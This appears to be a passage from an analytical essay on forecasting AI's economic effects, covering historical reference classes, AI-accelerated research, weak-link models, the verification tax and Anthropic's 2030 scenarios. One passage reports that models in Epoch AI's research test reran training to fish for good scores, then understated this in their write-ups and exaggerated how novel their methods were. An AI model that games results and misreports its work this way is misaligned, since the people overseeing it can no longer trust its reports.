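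*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important ways AI might change it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their calculation omits AI's help in producing new ideas. In a later newspaper column, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel therefore call 0.68 points a lower bound. But they also say that weak competition among AI companies could hold growth back. The calculation omits that too, so the figure is a lower bound only if the gain from new ideas is larger than the loss from weak competition.

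### Objections to the outside view

In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* co-author, objected to how people were using the term "outside view". They applied it to methods that included extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The research that gave the outside view its good reputation was about a narrower method, counting how often an event happened in a set of similar cases. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved any such set, and he thought the other uses gave methods credibility that the research didn't justify.

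By his standards, comparing AI with three computing waves is an analogy, because a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. A forecaster might also ask whether AI differs from the PC, the internet and the mobile phone more than they differ from one another. AI is fairly similar to them in how it spreads, but much less similar in what it can do.

Kokotajlo is right about the label, and a forecaster who says "analogy" will probably make more modest claims. But he says that every method on his list is useful in some situations, and asks only that people say which one they are using. Detailed reasoning about AI also has no long record of success that would justify preferring it to three weak precedents. Acemoglu reasoned from the details, as did Aghion and Bunel, and their forecasts differ by more than the electricity and computer surges do.

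A forecaster can also choose the reference class that gives the answer they want, citing the smartphone if they expect little from AI or the Industrial Revolution if they expect a great deal. The best defence is to make the forecast using several classes and publish all the results, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

Students of technological history raise the deeper problem that the patterns may come from the person looking for them. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology eventually levels off, but believes that successive technologies form "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. A sceptic can look at the same technologies and see only the levelling off. Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs a wider range of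 expertise than engineers can offer.

Engineers have no special authority over history, but historical claims can still be tested. Garfinkel traced a population estimate back to a single paragraph, which did not require sharing anyone's philosophy of progress. Everyone who relies on that estimate should now be less confident.

Economic historians add that circumstances matter as much as the technology. The surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s, for example, owed a good deal to labour-market conditions that won't recur. This is a strong objection to applying productivity figures from the 1920s to the 2020s, but a much weaker one to using past cases to learn how technologies raise productivity. Factories with electric motors and offices with PCs both gained most after people reorganised their work, despite different machines, decades and labour markets. Someone who expects AI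 to raise productivity quickly should therefore be able to explain why firms will need less reorganisation this time or complete it faster.

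## Arguments that AI will not follow the earlier waves

Most people who expect AI to depart from the pattern of the PC, the internet and the mobile phone give one or more of four reasons: nobody knows how capable AI will become, it may take the new jobs as well as the old ones, it is speeding up its own development, and it can do some of the work firms must do to adopt it. The best replies accept that AI is improving quickly but argue that something else will hold back its effects.

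### An unknown ceiling

The simplest argument comes from Evans, who says the industry knew the near-term limits of earlier hardware but doesn't know those of AI. If he is right, the earlier waves can't show where AI's abilities will stop. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that leading AI laboratories think AI systems may match or exceed people in virtually every kind of mental work within a decade.

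Recent progress supports the premise. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI systems on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for two other leading models. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is about four doublings in thirteen months. In the PC era, the number of transistors on a chip took roughly eight years to double four times.

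That comparison somewhat overstates AI's progress. If many failed projects fall just short of the professional standard, a small improvement in quality turns many failures into successes. Even so, nobody would have forecast such a rise by extrapolating from the history of the PC.

The argument is weakest where it moves from AI's abilities to its effects. Phone makers knew the limits of next year's phones and still did not foresee ride-hailing, so knowing the limits never helped forecasters much in predicting what people would do with the technology. And while the success rate on the index rose more than sixteenfold, American productivity kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Not knowing the limits of AI is a good reason to widen a forecast's range, but not much of a reason to shift its midpoint, since the limits could also turn out to be low.

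### Whether people would get the new jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the best answer to Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, which is that a displaced clerk, unlike a horse, can learn other work. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier machines. Those machines did a narrow range of things, so a farm worker replaced by a tractor could go and assemble cars. Amodei thinks AI will substitute for human labour in general. If it can do nearly all mental work, including any that new industries create, an analyst who loses her job has no similar job to move to. He adds that AI companies look for what each model does badly and train the next one to do it better, so the gaps that people might fill keep closing.

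Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, extends the argument to physical work. In slides for the Bank of England, he writes that AI and robots will ultimately be able to do any task, "if we let them". He lists several things that would keep people in work, but only temporarily, including the slow spread of the technology, unwritten knowledge, customers' trust in people, and the law.

In his 2024 essay *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, David Autor argues that AI could let people with less training make decisions now made by doctors, lawyers and engineers. American nurse practitioners already diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, which only doctors once did, and good software helps make that safe. Autor's later work with Neil Thompson shows that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Pay rises when automation takes over the easy parts of a job, because fewer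 people can do what is left. If it takes over the hard part, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers, more people can do the job and pay falls.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, Narayanan and Kapoor see another source of work in controlling AI, which they think will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

Autor's mechanism is real, but it works only if people keep some expert tasks, and Amodei denies that they will. The history of new work can't settle this, because in every earlier decade there were things that only people could do. It does show that Amodei's argument depends on how fast AI replaces workers, as well as how many kinds of work it can do. At the historical rate, about 11 percent of workers move into new kinds of work each decade. If AI took half of that new work and old jobs disappeared no faster than before, about one worker in twenty would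 be without a job after ten years. That is serious, but governments could plan for it. Mass unemployment would require old jobs to disappear much faster than they did in the PC and internet waves, which has not happened yet.

Korinek does not treat the outcome as settled. His work with Donghyun Suh, described in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), distinguishes cases in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse as AI approaches human ability.

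### AI that speeds up AI research

People did most of the thinking that went into better PCs. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner, then AI's abilities will grow faster than any trend drawn from earlier waves would predict. Scott Alexander gives this argument the most weight.

The contrast with the PC is a little less sharp than it sounds, because engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Chips still improved at a steady pace instead of an accelerating one, because the help from better computers went into overcoming harder problems. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

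There is now some direct evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

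The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders must therefore take part of the conclusion on trust, though METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

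A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing. Imagine that methods used to supply three units of progress in every five, and computing two. To reach ten units while computing still supplies two, methods must supply eight, or 2.7 times as many as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

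speed of finding methods = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments).

To make the left side of the equation two to three times as large without more computing, researchers' work has to increase four- to ninefold. Because people find the easy improvements first, Cotra raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Her model is very simple, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so the two figures may agree by luck.

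Whether each speed-up in research leads to another depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose a step is the amount of progress that once took a year, and the pace of research doubles after each step. If every step needs the same amount of work, the steps take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them fit into two years. If each step needs one and a half times as much work as the last, they take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and any number fit into four years. If each needs twice as much work as the last, every step takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate, which is roughly what happened with chips. The first case has the same arithmetic as von Foerster's population curve, so something must eventually interrupt it, though a great deal could happen before then.

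Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had so far seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic had also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI.) He writes that many people, including METR's own staff, had expected a smaller acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

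*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) points the other way. It describes a test in which Epoch AI's researchers asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Adjusted for its slow speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Two newer models could not fully match the published method even though they had probably learned it during training, so the models struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

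The METR and Epoch AI findings are compatible because METR measured people working with AI, while Epoch AI measured AI working alone. An AI that can't run a project can still make the person running it much faster. AI working alone can also outperform people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems developed methods to reduce faults such as deception in another model. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours. The task also suited AI very well because a benchmark scored every attempt immediately.

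There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speedup will compound. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that even if AI acquires the creativity and judgment it lacks, shortages of computing power or of data from real-world experiments could slow progress.

### Who does the integration work

People had to do all the work of complementary investment for electric motors and PCs. AI can write the software that links two databases, sort out badly kept records, and explain a new procedure to each employee. If this kind of labour was what slowed the earlier waves, and AI can do it, productivity should rise sooner than it did then.

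The second premise has some support. Epoch AI tested AI on its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Like integration, the tasks required finding the relevant background and using several tools. The two best models scored 65 percent on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. When one researcher had earlier tried to automate his own tasks, AI failed at all of them.

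But AI companies' behaviour suggests that integration still needs people. OpenAI sends engineers to work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* takes this as a sign that AI companies are coming to accept the need for such work. The first premise is also only partly true, because cheap engineering labour would not have persuaded factory owners to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked.

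New firms may matter more than old ones because a company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as Uber had no fleet of licensed cabs. If AI shortens the delay, it will probably do so first in industries that newcomers can enter easily.

### Limits outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that AI will spread slowly however capable it becomes. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Better AI shortens the first stage, but the benefits and risks come mostly from the later ones.

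Their example of the last stage is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone. Better technology has existed for years, but many organisations would have to agree and change together. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation shields the slow steps from change. In a legal dispute, if both sides can draft documents twice as fast, each may file twice as many, and the case may end no sooner.

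The need for real-world testing sets another limit. A hospital can learn how often a diagnostic system harms patients only by using it on patients and waiting, however much computation the system uses.

In his reply to them, Alexander was surprised that they said so little about AI improving itself. He also argued that they had no reason to expect AI to stop near human ability. Evolution on the African savannah did not select for accurate political forecasting, so it is unlikely to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be.

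Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people get better by using tools, including AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, where much of the outcome is unpredictable. They also say that an AI that redesigns itself still faces the same regulators, customers and procedures. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

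That footnote matters more now than when they wrote it in September 2025. They thought then that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but fourteen months later METR found that AI's help was doubling one company's pace. That is part of the way to the closed loop Alexander has in mind.

Their general point still holds, because METR found nothing that would shorten a clinical trial. But the limits they describe are strong in medicine and aviation and weak in software, advertising and AI research, so a forecast that applies them evenly to the whole economy will be wrong for some sectors. They also say that many of these limits *should* exist, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Governments and firms could remove some of them if they feared falling behind a competitor.

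### Weak links

Economists have a more exact version of the claim that slow steps hold back fast ones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat production as a chain of tasks in which a strong link cannot make up for a weak one.

Take an insurance worker who spends 30 minutes reading each claim, 20 minutes writing a decision and 10 minutes on a call that the law requires a person to make. She finishes one claim an hour, or eight in a working day. If AI does the reading and writing instantly, only the call remains, and she finishes 48. After that, an AI a thousand times as capable adds nothing, because the call still takes 10 minutes. In general,

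largest possible gain = 1 / (share of the time that AI cannot save),

which here is 1 / (10/60), or sixfold. Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to programmers. If half their time goes on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double their output.

Jones and Tonetti built a model on this principle, matched it to American history, and included the automation of research as well as ordinary production. In the model, growth speeds up slowly, and output is 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

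*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related result using a model in which every person and machine has many different abilities in varying degrees, and firms form around whoever and whatever is available. In this model, AI can improve rapidly in many fields while the economy changes relatively little.

There are two good answers to the weak-link argument. First, the cap can be far away. Six times as many claims per worker would be a larger gain than any the PC brought to an office. Second, firms can work on the weak link itself. The insurer might persuade legislators to require the call only for disputed claims, or AI might learn to make the call. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies this to the whole economy. As long as production needs scarce human thinking, AI remains a tool and growth stays limited. If production stops needing human thinking,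 growth accelerates until machines and other physical capital become the scarce input.

The argument is therefore strong on timing but weak on the final outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Each stage removed some weak links but left others, so AI would break this pattern only if it removed nearly all those that remain.

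### The case that AI will do less than computers did

Frey thinks it would be lucky if AI even matched the computer boom. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. An article that a researcher found online was the same one she would have found in a library, and a spreadsheet could spread a wrong figure but did not add arithmetic errors of its own. AI produces the work itself, and its mistakes can look right. Whoever is responsible for the result must therefore check it, using the same expertise that AI was meant to replace, a burden Frey calls the verification tax.

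A lawyer who needs four hours to write a motion might have AI draft it in ten minutes, then spend three hours checking the citations and reasoning. She would save 50 minutes, or about a fifth of her time. If checking took more than 3 hours and 50 minutes, it would be faster to write the motion herself. Skipping the check is risky, as the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell found in 2026 when opposing lawyers spotted invented citations in one of its court filings.

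Frey supports the argument with two experiments. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service workers, whose answers are easy to judge, by about 14 percent. But in a trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI. The METR result is a poor guide to the present because the trial used the AI of early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data on how AI speeds up programmers.

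Epoch AI's research test is better evidence for his view. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all, and exaggerated how new the methods were. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result, which is a fairly clear example of the verification tax.

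AI's work should need less checking as AI improves, though. A firm has to check every draft if one in twenty contains a serious error, but if only one in ten thousand does, it can check a sample, as it already does with the work of trusted employees. Computers can also do some of the checking, by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. Frey's case is strongest where errors are harmful and hard to see, as in law and medicine. He may also be right that if firms hire fewer beginners, as some already seem to be doing in jobs exposed to AI, they will later have fewer people who know enough to catch its mistakes.

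### Putting history and the arguments together

A forecaster can use the record of past waves as a starting point and then ask how much each argument should move it. Earlier examples gave a 10 percent chance that AI would turn out much larger than an ordinary wave, and four calm years in the labour market reduced that to 8.6 percent. Now add METR's finding. If a doubling of the pace of research by the fourth year would occur in half of the much larger waves and in a tenth of ordinary ones, the probability becomes

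(0.5 × 0.086) / (0.5 × 0.086 + 0.1 × 0.914) = 0.043 / 0.134, or about 32 percent.

The 0.5 and the 0.1 are invented, and most of the disagreement is over what they should be. Alexander might put them even further apart. Narayanan and Kapoor would put them close together, since they think faster research is weak evidence about effects on society, and the answer would then stay near 8.6 percent. The calculation shows that people can accept the same history and the same measurement and still reach very different answers, but it does not settle the dispute.

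Korinek and Jones, with three colleagues at Anthropic, used scenarios instead. Their model, described in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI may leave a task alone, help with it, take it over or create a new one, and workers who lose their tasks have to look for jobs in other occupations. Readers can enter their own assumptions. The results below come from Korinek and colleagues, Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

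| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Yearly growth | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | About 15% |
| Unemployment | Hardly changed | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| White-collar employment | Little effect | Down about 4% | Down more than 20% |
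| Nearest precedent | The internet | The internet and electricity at once | None |

Going by Brown's comparison in the last row, a forecaster who trusts the earlier waves will choose the first column. The substantial scenario assumes that AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly without human help, but that firms do not yet use it for everything it can do. The extreme scenario assumes that AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work and that almost no new jobs replace the lost ones. Because it assumes Amodei's argument, it cannot be evidence for it.

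Even in the extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is about a third larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is close to 0.60. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) emphasises this, which usefully corrects the idea that a falling share must mean falling pay. This result would be little comfort to the white-collar workers who had lost their jobs, because the same total would be divided very differently.

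Anthropic sells AI, and its economists do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. They leave out recessions, financial crises, political opposition, catastrophic accidents and robots that could do physical work. The range of scenarios could easily be wider. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most about 1.6 percent to American GDP over ten years with a scenario in which the world economy grows by 30 percent a year from 2028. That scenario is based on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

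An unlikely scenario can still have a large effect on an average. A forecaster who gave the three scenarios probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent would expect GDP to be about 6.7 percent higher in 2030 (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32). Almost half of that gain comes from the least likely scenario. The most likely outcome would still be a gain of 1.6 percent, so someone planning for the most likely future should use the forecast differently from someone insuring against the worst one.

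Expert surveys combine the evidence less openly, since each person weighs it privately. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The extreme scenario requires AI to come close to this level by 2030.

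"Every occupation" is a demanding standard, and AI could transform the economy well before meeting it. The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment and before the latest results on the Remote Labor Index. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years. This conflicts with the panel's forecast less than it seems to, because Korinek is describing what would follow automation, while the panel was estimating how soon AI will reach a certain level. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* also points to work by Tom Davidson on how demanding the conditions for such growth are.

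### Observations that would favour each view

These arguments imply different predictions for the next few years, so some should seem much more or much less plausible by about 2029.

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI working alone matches human research methods it has never seen, and each gain in ability comes sooner than the last | AI that accelerates its own development |
| New kinds of work appear, but employers give most of it to AI | Amodei and Korinek on jobs |
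| Nurses, paralegals and technicians use AI to make decisions once reserved for experts, and earn more | Autor on expertise |
| Large hospitals, banks and government departments redesign their work around AI within two or three years | AI that does its own integration |
| AI completes nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index while productivity still grows by about 2 percent a year | Narayanan and Kapoor, and weak links |
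| AI makes fewer errors, but people still spend most of the time it saves on checking | Frey |

Revenue growth is often cited, but it is less useful to a forecaster. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth shows that customers want AI, and it gives the companies more money for computing. But customers also pay for tools whose benefits are still years away, as they did with PCs.

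Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and effects on productivity are growing. Growth of 15 percent a year would be unmistakable in the national figures within months, but the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point a year, which a recession or a revision to the statistics could hide for most of the decade. Repeating Epoch AI's research test on each new model would be quicker and cheaper, as long as the researchers choose a method that is not in the model's training data.
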